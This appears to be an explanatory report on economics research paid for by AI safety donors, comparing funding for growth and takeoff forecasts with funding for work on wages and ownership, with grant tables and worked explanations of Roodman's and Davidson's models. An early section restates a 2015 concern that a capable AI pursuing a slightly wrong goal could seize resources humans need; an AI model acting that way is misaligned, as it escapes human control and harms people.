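# Growth forecasts and the distribution of gains in AI economics paid for by safety donors

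## The donors, the two kinds of economics and the dispute

Safety donors are foundations and individuals who fund work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. They mostly pay for technical research, policy work and the training of new researchers, but they have also funded economics research. Much of that research is about whether AI could make world output grow many times faster than it does now, how soon and how abruptly that might happen, and how fast the computing power behind AI is growing. Less of it is about who would earn the income and own the machines. People who follow the field disagree about why distribution gets less attention and whether the donors should change that.

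### Who the donors are

Coefficient Giving is the largest safety donor. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and its earlier publications still carry that name. It grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put its giving so far at $7 billion, most of it from the couple's fortune. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

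Only some of this goes to AI. Coefficient Giving also funds malaria vaccines, lead removal, housing reform and farm animal welfare, among other things. How much it spends on AI safety is partly guesswork. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies in places on its compiler's best guesses, has about $400 million for 2025, against $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, and $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, wrote that Coefficient Giving outspends almost every other funder in AI safety by a factor of ten or more. On the bulletin's numbers that is true of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and too strong for Longview. But a lead of roughly seven to one is still large enough to raise the problems he describes, among them that many grantees depend on one organization for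 their survival and that its blind spots can become serious points of failure. (Lewars runs a donor advisory himself and acknowledges the conflict of interest.)

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his money by helping to build Skype. He was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, now part of Google, and that experience first alarmed him about superhuman AI, as Kahn (2020) reported in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*. He was later an early investor in Anthropic too. In 2020 he held most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and his five-year pledge tied each year's donations to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. For 2024 he owed 20,000 times that year's lowest price, or $42 million. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, he reported giving $51 million.

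Much of Tallinn's money moves through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where organizations apply and a changing group of independent assessors recommends grants. The donors' priorities guide the assessors but don't bind them. The fund started in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn, given through an intermediary. It expected to distribute $63.64 million in its main round for 2026, and many of those grants list both Tallinn and Moskovitz as sources. The two largest fortunes in the field therefore now support some of the same grants, although the fund's assessors are different people from Coefficient Giving's staff.

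The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded in 2014, campaigns and makes grants. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, who made a very large gift in 2021. According to its *Finances*, the institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to charities, and takes no money from Big Tech or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Tallinn still sits on its five-member board.

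### What they want to prevent

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a scale that could set back or end civilization. Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for placing AI in that category in a brief first look at the subject, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its two main concerns were that people could misuse very capable AI, as a weapon or a tool of social control, and that they could lose control of it. A capable system pursuing a slightly wrong goal might seize resources that humans need, even if it had no malice and understood what its makers wanted. Open Philanthropy also thought progress might come so fast that society would be unprepared.

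Coefficient Giving (2025) makes a familiar economic argument for philanthropic spending on AI safety. Companies are rewarded quickly for making their AI more capable, while the risks are distant and fall largely on other people, so competing companies will spend too little on safety. Coefficient Giving chooses causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). Tuna told Stanford PACS in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that the AI safety work involves finding out what the most advanced systems can do, developing technical and policy safeguards, and bringing more people into the field.

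Economics is a marginal part of that program. The 2015 paper named economics among the kinds of research a donor could fund. It also listed "technological disemployment", the loss of jobs to machines, among concerns that Open Philanthropy had not examined closely and might return to.

Effective altruism is a movement that aims at "using reason and evidence to help others as much as possible", as Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, put it to Smith. Its followers compare causes by how much good an extra dollar would do. The movement's reputation fell sharply after the cryptocurrency business of its best-known patron, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed. Berger still shares the goal but concedes that the label has "a lot of baggage".

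Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks today, because far more people may live then than are alive now. On this view, a catastrophe that ended civilization would prevent all later lives as well as ending present ones, so even a small reduction in its probability is very valuable. The harm to people alive now is reason enough to fear such a catastrophe, even without longtermism. But longtermism makes almost any problem that civilization would survive look small by comparison, and both critics and defenders of the donors use this point in their arguments.

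### Two kinds of economics

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Economists use a production function to describe how much output an economy gets from a given number of hours of labor, amount of capital (machines, buildings, software, computer chips) and state of technology. Growth economics studies how labor and capital build up and how technology improves. AI matters to it because a machine that can do a person's job changes what counts as labor, and factories can make chips much faster than populations grow.

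Most of the terms in the donors' forecasts belong to this kind of economics. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Full automation means machines can do every economically valuable task at least as well as people. Explosive growth is growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, measured it as the time AI would need to go from 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so if a new method needs half as many calculations for the same result, the same chips count double. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* includes reports on growth, takeoff and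 how much computing power transformative AI might require.

Distributional analysis is the study of who receives income and who owns wealth, rather than how large the totals are. For example, in an invented village of 100 people, everyone works for the same wage, and ten of them also own all the capital in equal parts. The village produces $10 million a year. Of this, 60% goes to wages (the labor share) and 40% to the owners of capital (the capital share). Everyone earns a wage of $60,000, and each owner collects another $400,000.

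Now output doubles. Who gets the second $10 million?

| | Labor share | Wage per person | Capital income per owner | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 60% | $60,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| After, labor share unchanged | 60% | $120,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| After, labor share halved | 30% | $60,000 | $1,400,000 | $200,000 |
| After, labor share cut to a quarter | 15% | $30,000 | $1,700,000 | $200,000 |

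A forecaster who predicts that average income will double to $200,000 is right in all three futures, although nobody in the village receives that amount. In one future everybody's income doubles, in another the ninety villagers without capital gain nothing, and in the last those ninety lose half their income.

The table is based on the rule that total wages equal the labor share times output. If output grows by a factor *g* while the labor share moves from *s*₀ to *s*₁, and the number of workers stays the same, the average wage changes by a factor of *g* × *s*₁/*s*₀. So workers as a group gain only if output grows by a larger factor than the labor share shrinks.

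This gives someone who cares only about workers a good reason to be interested in growth. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in less than three at 30%. Ten years at 30% would multiply output almost fourteen times, so the labor share could fall from 60% to under 5% without total wages falling below their starting level. But predicting whether wages will rise requires forecasting both *g* and the labor share, because the same machines that raise output may also lower that share.

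Changes in the labor share depend a good deal on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose capital becomes much more plentiful while the number of workers stays the same. If the elasticity is above 1, capital and labor are gross substitutes. Firms can easily use the new machines in place of people, so a larger part of income goes to capital. If the elasticity is below 1, capital and labor are gross complements. Firms then need people to work with the machines, and because workers are scarce relative to machines, the labor share rises.

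Even the labor share does not determine who is rich, because people can also get income from wealth they own, such as shares, land or machines. If all 100 villagers owned equal parts of the capital, each would receive $200,000 in all three futures. In the last, that would be $30,000 in wages and $170,000 from capital. A falling labor share hurts people who live from wages and own little. Ownership therefore matters more as automation advances, and so do taxes and public payments, which can move income from owners to everyone else. Actual wages, unlike those in the village, are also very unequal, and AI might well raise some people's pay while lowering others'.

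Many growth models leave all of this out by design. They use a representative agent, a single average household that stands for everyone. This household does all the work and owns all the capital, so a shift from wages to profits doesn't change its total income. The simplification is often sensible for questions about total output, but a model of the village built this way would have one household with $200,000, and the three futures in the table would look the same.

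### The dispute

Part of the disagreement is factual and concerns whether the research that safety donors paid for leans toward growth and timing, and by how much. Counting money, papers or staff time could give quite different ratios, and a survey of AI's effects on jobs could reasonably count as research on either growth or distribution. Open Philanthropy's published selection of staff writings on AI contains several long forecasts of growth and timing and nothing mainly about wages or the ownership of AI. This suggests a lean toward growth and timing, but the evidence is fairly weak because the list shows what employees wrote, not what the organization funded, and Open Philanthropy disclaimed any institutional view. Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote most of those forecasts, both left in 2025.

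There is also some evidence that the donors' interests extend beyond growth. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* named "research on the economics of AI" as a field the donor wanted to build up, and did not restrict it to growth. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for $10–30 million of work on AI and human wellbeing, with particular attention to people in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That program plainly covers who benefits from AI, though health and wellbeing are a different subject from income and ownership.

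The rest of the disagreement is about why the research is lopsided, if it is, and whether that is a fault. A funder with a narrow purpose will fund a narrow range of work, and donors are not obliged to study everything. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, debated Berger on how much donors owe the public an explanation in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* in July 2026. Reich holds that large-scale philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence and deserves scrutiny like any other exercise of power. Berger sees it as continuous with small personal gifts, in which people act on their own idea of the good, and thinks Reich's demand for public justification leaves too little room for individual freedom. Someone who agrees with Berger will mostly want to know whether the donors chose their research agenda well by their own standards, while someone who agrees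 with Reich can object to a lopsided agenda even if they did.

There are three common views of the imbalance. The first is that donors who want to prevent catastrophe should study growth and timing before they study how the gains are divided, because growth and timing determine how long the world has to prepare. The second is that the imbalance follows from the donors' worldview, which treats the size of the future economy as far more important than who owns it. The third is that the imbalance is a mistake even by the donors' own aims, because control of advanced AI by a few owners could itself be a catastrophe or lead to one.

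The first two positions are compatible, since a donor's background can explain a choice that was also correct. The first and third conflict over whether the ownership of AI changes the odds of catastrophe, and whether questions about wages and wealth can safely wait.

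## What safety donors paid for, 2015 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's best-known economic research came from its own staff, who wrote four long reports on growth and timing between 2020 and 2023. Its largest outside grants in the area went to Epoch AI and a laboratory at MIT, which mostly measure AI progress and computing. As early as 2015, safety donors also paid for research on taxes, wealth and work, but the sums were far smaller until Coefficient Giving announced a new program in June 2026.

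### Reports by Open Philanthropy's staff

David Roodman's 2020 model, fitted to estimates of world output over the last 12,000 years, predicts that growth will keep speeding up and become explosive within a couple of decades. The same year, Ajeya Cotra drafted a forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, based on the computing power it might need. She put the chance at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100.

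In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson asked whether economic history and theory give good reasons to dismiss forecasts of explosive growth, and concluded that they don't. He put at least a 10% probability on AI driving explosive growth this century, and at least 25% on growth slowing so much by 2100 that the world economy would double only every 50 years or so. His 2023 report examined takeoff speed.

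Davidson explained that a foundation wanted growth forecasts because the case for spending on AI risk rather than on something else is stronger if AI's effects are larger and come sooner. Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year. If economists had strong grounds to expect 3% growth until 2100, those would also have been strong grounds to reject her forecast, and with it part of the case for the whole program. The growth research was therefore a check on a funding decision, which a study of wages would not have provided.

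This is a fairly innocent explanation of the in-house lean, and I think it's right as far as it goes.

It doesn't explain why nobody on the staff went on to write about wages or ownership once the growth question had an answer. The staff probably knew about the subject, because Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, two economists who had surveyed AI's possible effects on wages and the labor share as well as on growth, both reviewed drafts of Davidson's report. Davidson also warned that explosive growth would not necessarily be good, since that depends on how it affects human welfare.

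### Grants to Epoch AI and MIT

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that measures trends in AI and forecasts where they lead. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving, including those made under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
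| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| Total | $47,845,707 | |

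About 92% of this is general support, which Epoch can spend as it sees fit, and the October 2026 grant alone is almost half the total. No grant is earmarked for growth models. In Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, the donor described a group that studies trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of transformative AI. Economics entered the description later. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* covers the $4.1 million grant and adds AI's "subsequent economic impacts" to the things Epoch helps to forecast. (Good Ventures dates that award to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does.)

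So $47.8 million overstates spending on growth economics, because much of Epoch's work is hardly economics, such as testing models on mathematics or tracking data center construction. Epoch also chooses its own questions and seeks full editorial independence when it works with partners.

General support still reflects a donor's preferences. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, Coefficient Giving told applicants for general support that it expects their plans to "closely align" with their own earlier successful work. A funder that keeps renewing Epoch's support, most recently with its largest grant to Epoch so far, presumably likes the questions Epoch picks.

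Other safety donors have given Epoch much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made two grants totaling $646,000 in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025. Those were also for general support.

The MIT money is more clearly connected to growth. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing there, received four grants from Open Philanthropy between 2020 and 2025. Open Philanthropy said the first, for $550,688, was for research on how better algorithms affect economic growth, how much computing machine learning uses, and what deep learning projects cost. The second was $13,277,348 over four years and let Thompson hire staff and expand his lab, according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*. MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project* describes the resulting project as an effort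 to analyze "how progress in computing creates economic growth".

Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2023)* lists a third grant, of $2,911,324, in July 2023. Open Philanthropy confirmed that the 2025 grant was $3.6 million for "modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing". The four grants total about $20.3 million. "Impacts" is broad enough to cover jobs and wages, so the later grants don't limit Thompson to studying growth.

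Epoch and Thompson's lab together received about $68.2 million from Coefficient Giving, which is a lot for economics research but not for this donor. Going by Epoch's dates, the grants to the two groups in 2025 came to $12.2 million, about 3% of the roughly $400 million that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety that year.

Grants for growth research alone were very small. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford $30,000 to ask economists how likely a large increase in world economic growth was, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Economist Survey*, an entry in an online database of grants. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as part of its longtermism work.

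### What Epoch publishes on economics

Because the grants leave Epoch free to choose its subjects, its publications are better evidence of what the money buys than the grants themselves. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* is meant to cover jobs and wages as well as growth. The ten items there dated from May 20 to October 6, 2026 can each be sorted under one subject, the main one in its title and summary.

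"Growth" here means total output, how fast it rises, and the automation of research that might speed it up. "Compute" means chips, data centers and the price of running AI. "Jobs and wages" covers the work people do and what they earn, and "ownership" covers who holds capital or receives the income from it.

| Subject | Count | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5 | China's exposure to chip supply shocks; how many AI agents the chips shipped through 2027 could run; the falling price of AI performance; computing infrastructure's share of US output; the leading AI companies' share of the world's AI computing |
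| Growth | 3 | Nvidia income missing from US output statistics; limits on splitting research among many AI systems; a proposal for tracking the automation of AI research |
| Jobs and wages | 1 | A survey of US workers who give AI tasks they once gave to other people |
| Ownership | 1 | A classification of proposals for universal redistribution after artificial general intelligence |

That makes eight items on growth and compute and two on distribution. None is mainly about pay.

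Two of these placements are debatable. The proposal for tracking research automation is modeled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, so it could count as research on jobs. The piece on the leading companies' share of computing could count as research on ownership, although it measures use. Moving both would make the split six to four. Ten items from less than five months are also a small sample, and counting titles gives a short newsletter the same weight as a long report. The lean toward growth and compute is probably real, but its size depends a good deal on who sorts the items.

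Epoch seems to have people who can work on distribution as well as growth. Trammell is an author of three of the ten items, two on growth and the one on redistribution.

### How Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals sort the subjects

A call for proposals shows what a donor wants before anyone has applied. The six subject areas in Coefficient Giving's call on AI governance, which closed on January 25, 2026, were technical governance, government policy, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law (including liability and antitrust), and strategic analysis. Under strategic analysis, Coefficient Giving listed "takeoff speeds and timelines" among the topics it wanted. Wages, taxes and the ownership of AI did not appear in any of the six descriptions.

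The call also excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". This rule applies to every subject and doesn't ban research on distribution. Coefficient Giving said it would consider exceptional proposals outside the six areas if they were relevant to catastrophic risk. But an economist who studies wealth has to argue that wealth matters for catastrophe, while one who studies takeoff speeds can point to the list of areas.

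*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a 2026 guide for researchers who want to enter the field, offers an argument linking inequality to AI catastrophe. In this argument, growth affects inequality, which affects how people vote. Votes shape the rules that politicians write for AI, and those rules shape the race between companies, which could end in a catastrophe with misaligned AI. An assessor might reasonably find that chain too long, because each step weakens the link between a study of inequality and the outcome the donor wants to prevent, whereas a study of takeoff speeds bears directly on how much time there is.

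Coefficient Giving's June 2026 *Request for Proposals* on global health and wellbeing, a $10–30 million program, is about income as much as health. The funder worries that AI could close off one of the ways poor countries have grown richer. Call centers and software outsourcing could disappear, factories could move back to rich countries, and inequality between countries could rise. Governments that depend on taxing wages could lose the revenue that pays for their health and welfare systems.

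Some of the projects it suggested are plainly distributional analysis:

- a program of 12 to 18 months on how countries with weak tax administrations could replace shrinking revenue from labor, including by taxing income from capital
- a quarterly tracker of income, hours and employment in outsourcing, transcription and content moderation
- a map of the occupations in poorer countries that AI threatens, adjusted for informal work
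- a small team inside a government to redesign cash transfers for a time of job losses

The call starts from the donor's own growth research. Coefficient Giving wrote that explosive growth from AI could give the world the means to end poverty, but that the poor might not get a share of the new wealth.

The program is for outcomes "not catastrophic or human extinction-level but still discontinuous". Coefficient Giving distinguished these from the focus of its Navigating Transformative AI Fund, which covers catastrophic risk. It therefore treats the speed of AI progress as a question about catastrophe, and the loss of jobs and tax revenue as a question about welfare.

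This call would fill only part of the gap. Its suggested projects don't include work on who should own AI companies or computing power, and the closest topic is taxing capital income. Rich countries are eligible, but the emphasis is on poor ones. Coefficient Giving said it preferred new organizations and practical work to academic papers specified in advance. Part of the money will go to subjects like clinical trials and drug regulation, so the amount for income and taxes could be well below $10 million.

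### Exceptions, and who paid for them

The earliest exception came in January 2015, around when the field's organized funding began. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants, which the Future of Life Institute would distribute. CSER (2015), a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk, reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the first round of grants.

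The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers. One project studied redistribution during the move to a fully automated economy. It started from the concern that as machines take over more work, more people may need support, and the unemployed could eventually be a majority, but higher taxes on those who still produce could discourage the effort that further progress depends on. The project looked for the path of taxes and subsidies that would do best over the whole transition. Another grant paid for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work.

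The same round supported AI Impacts, a project on when human-level AI might arrive and whether progress would come in sudden jumps, so both kinds of question had funding at the start. Musk and Open Philanthropy both contributed to the round, so no particular project can be attributed to either donor alone.

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), from the Future of Humanity Institute, named labor displacement and inequality among the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the institute. The agenda shows that people close to the donors were thinking about these subjects, but it didn't fund research on them.

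*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) is the best-known work from this circle on wages and growth together. The survey gives about as much weight to wages and the labor share as to output. It would be a strong counterexample if a safety donor had paid for it directly, but there is little evidence that one did. Trammell and Korinek acknowledged Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, the Brookings Institution and the University of Virginia's business school, but no safety donor. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in the same circle, lists an earlier version among its research papers, which suggests an institutional connection and perhaps indirect support.

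Korinek's own position is similar. His website, *Anton Korinek*, lists him as the center's Economics of AI Lead and includes labor markets and inequality among his research subjects. The Future of Life Institute also made one small direct grant of $109,564 for his research on the economics of transformative AI. Its notice, *University of Virginia* (2025), doesn't restrict the topic further.

The Future of Life Institute has done more on the concentration of power than on wages. In 2024 it offered up to $4 million for projects to counter the concentration of power through AI. That year it was also a partner in Threshold 2030, a conference where the nonprofit Convergence Analysis brought together economists and forecasters to analyze AI's economic effects.

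Open Philanthropy paid for a few meetings on broad economic themes. It reports giving Stanford $120,000 for a workshop on the economic and societal impacts of transformative AI. Another grant of up to $50,000 helped the World Economic Forum hold a workshop on policies for prosperity and human wellbeing, according to Longterm Wiki's *World Economic Forum — Global AI Council Workshop*. Open Philanthropy also gave $1,071,000 over two years to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large surveys of expert predictions, for a panel on AI's capabilities, adoption and economic impacts.

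The same institute produced the strongest exception. Karger and Kuusela (2026) led a study of AI's effects on the US economy and credited a grant from Open Philanthropy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they and their colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. Besides growth, they asked about employment, the wealth of the richest 10%, and six policies, including a universal basic income and a job guarantee.

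In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms people at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. In that scenario, the median forecast was that the richest 10% of Americans would hold 75% of national wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050, a level last reached in 1939. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline. Yet they expected economic growth of only about 3.5% a year.

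Explosive growth is almost nine times faster than that. Most of the economists evidently think AI could change who works and who is rich without growth coming close to explosive. If they are right, a donor can't learn about distribution just by waiting to see whether growth becomes explosive. The study collects judgments, though, and doesn't model how wealth would become concentrated.

### How far the imbalance goes

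The premise that safety donors favored growth over distribution holds for Open Philanthropy between 2020 and 2025. Its staff wrote about growth and timing, and its big outside grants went to groups that mainly study AI trends and computing. The size of the imbalance is harder to estimate. If only a tenth of the $68.2 million for Epoch and MIT paid for research on growth or takeoff, that would be $6.8 million. The forecasting panel and the two workshops cost at most $1.24 million together, and none of them was only about distribution. Growth would then have received more than five times as much as distribution, but the tenth is a guess, and the $1.24 million may leave out the grant behind the study of wealth.

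The premise is much weaker for 2026. The wealth forecasts came out, Epoch published on redistribution, and Coefficient Giving set aside $10–30 million for a program centered on jobs and taxes. Even $10 million is more than the invented $6.8 million. But Epoch's $22.7 million grant came four months after the call opened, so support for research on AI trends was growing too.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't fit the premise in any period. It supported research on redistribution in its first grant round and later turned to the concentration of power, though it spent little on economics of any kind. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Epoch about $1.2 million in general support, which is too little to show whether they preferred research on growth or on distribution.

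## How the growth and takeoff models work, and where distribution drops out

The growth and takeoff forecasts from Open Philanthropy and Epoch use versions of the same feedback loop. An economy spends part of its output on machines and research, which then raise its output. If people have to operate the machines, the loop weakens as people become scarce, but growth can hold steady or speed up if the machines can do the work themselves.

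### The feedback loop

Suppose output (Y) depends on technology (A), capital (K) and labor (L):

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

The ^ sign means "to the power of". Growth rates then follow a simple rule:

growth of Y = growth of A + 0.4 × growth of K + 0.6 × growth of L

A hypothetical economy produces $100 a year, has $300 worth of machines that never wear out, and reinvests 20% of its output. Its stock of machines grows by 6.7% in the first year. With no new workers or technology, each 1% increase in machines raises output by 0.4%, so output grows by 2.7%. Growth slows in later years because the stock of machines grows faster than the output that pays for new ones. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

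If machines can do everything that workers do, each new machine adds to labor as well as to capital, so K, L and output all grow by 6.7% every year. If research also improves technology by 25% each time the number of machines doubles, each doubling multiplies output by 2.5, and the next doubling comes sooner.

| What the economy can build | Growth at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
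|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Capital and labor | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Capital, labor and technology | 8.8% | 11.2% | 15.3% | 24.4% |

Growth economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. The rows differ only in how many inputs are accumulable. In the bottom row, growth passes 30% after about 33 years.

The exponent on L is also labor's share of income, 60%, if firms compete and pay for each input according to what it adds to output. But in the lower two rows machines supply labor too, and their owners collect part of that 60%. Working out how much is left for people takes one more calculation, which a growth forecaster can skip.

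### Roodman's fit to 12,000 years of output

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, tested whether history resembles the bottom row. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when world output was $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people living on $400 a year), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. A growth rate that rises with the size of the economy fits the data very well, whereas a constant rate fits badly.

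Without its random shocks, his equation is roughly

growth rate of Y = c × Y^b

where c and b are positive constants that he estimated from the data. If b were 0.5, an economy four times as large would grow twice as fast, and each doubling would take about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 20 years, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 70. This is why such models reach infinite output on a definite date.

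Roodman simulated 10,000 futures from 2019, and the median date at which output became infinite was 2047. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gave the more usable result, a 50% chance that growth would reach at least 30% a year by 2043. Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and that something missing from the model would have to intervene, rather than as a literal forecast. In a version of the model where growth uses up natural resources, output exploded and then collapsed.

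The acceleration comes from technology. A second person can use an idea without taking it away from the first, so one discovery can raise productivity everywhere. Roodman's example starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, each input then gains four units instead of one, going from 2 to 6. Tripling all four inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36.

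The model fits worst in the last two centuries, which matter most for a forecast. Roodman estimated it using only data before a given date, then used it to predict the next observation. Its predictions were too low for the 19th century and too high after 1990. Davidson noted that models of this kind typically imply growth of about 7% today, more than twice the actual rate. Anchoring the forecast to actual growth delayed the predicted explosion by about 40 years.

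In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, though they weren't entirely serious. That date has now passed, and the population growth rate has roughly halved since its peak in 1968. The long-run pattern has some value, but it is weak evidence about any particular decade, especially because the early figures are largely conjecture.

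The fitted equation has a single variable, world output, so it leaves out individual incomes. The version with several inputs does include labor, but its exponents are fixed, so labor's share of output would be the same in the Stone Age as in 2047. Until about 1800, which covers nearly all of Roodman's 12,000 years, world output rose enormously, mainly because the population grew. Most people still lived barely above subsistence, and the typical person got little or no richer. Leaving out distribution is harmless in a model of total output, but we can't infer living standards from his curve.

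### Davidson on explosive growth by 2100

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that the long acceleration of growth ended because more output no longer led to more people. Before about 1880, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, and income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since. AI that could do people's work would restore the loop, because an economy can turn output into more AI systems.

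Davidson's other argument uses economists' models of growth over the past century instead of ancient history. He assumed that capital could easily replace labor in these models. Capital's share of output then rises, extra capital runs into diminishing returns more slowly, and growth speeds up. In the equation above, the weight on K would rise from 0.4 toward 1. If it reached 0.9, the same 6.7% growth in machines would add 6% to output instead of 2.7%. The condition for explosive growth is often that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor exceeds 1. In models that divide work into tasks, automating a fixed set of them boosts growth only temporarily, and lasting acceleration requires either steady, continuing automation or full automation.

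In this argument, the rising capital share causes the faster growth, so anyone who accepts the forecast on these grounds also accepts that labor's share will fall. Davidson used the capital share to forecast growth but didn't examine what people would earn.

Davidson used income data as evidence in his forecast. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether the US was approaching explosive growth, using measures such as real wages and capital's share of income. Five showed no movement toward it, and the other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would arrive around 2100. The data ended in about 2014. Davidson lowered his odds of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed them for the second half of the century. Growth forecasters therefore have a reason to track wages and profits even if they aren't interested in how those gains are distributed.

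Davidson estimated the chance of explosive growth at 10% or more by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that capable enough AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that growth then explodes. His best guess, given in an appendix, was about 30%. The economists in the survey he consulted were far more skeptical. All of them were 90% confident that growth per person would average less than 5% through 2100, but the survey didn't mention AI. Progress in AI since 2021 is mainly evidence about whether capable enough AI will arrive in time, and it is still about as hard to judge whether growth would then explode.

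### Effective compute and takeoff speed

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treated takeoff as a journey with a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The speed depends on three things:

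effective compute in the largest training run = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson first estimated that human investment alone would raise effective compute about threefold a year, enough for a 10,000-fold increase in eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks raised the estimate to 12 years. But AI would also speed up research on chips and algorithms, and including this lowered the estimate to about five years.

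Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions, using code that Epoch AI wrote for the project. The median time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them was about three years. In a tenth of the runs it was under 10 months, and in another tenth it was over 12 years. Davidson's own range was wider because the model leaves out both sudden breakthroughs and delays in putting AI to use.

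Compute trends provide data on the speed. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Suppose the largest training runs grow at the same rate and software doubles each year, as Davidson thought it roughly did. Effective compute then grows fivefold a year and covers a factor of 10,000 in 5.7 years. At the 2023 rate of chip growth, it would take 3.7 years. Both figures ignore AI's own contribution to research, and chip sales are only a rough stand-in for training runs. A larger problem is that nobody has measured the distance, and better data on chips can't show whether the factor is 10,000 or a thousand times that.

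Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses wages to define "20% of cognitive tasks", weighting each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. World output was about $100 trillion and about half went to labor, so 20% of tasks is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. The weights stay fixed at their 2020 values, and the headline result doesn't include what the same people earn after AI takes over their tasks.

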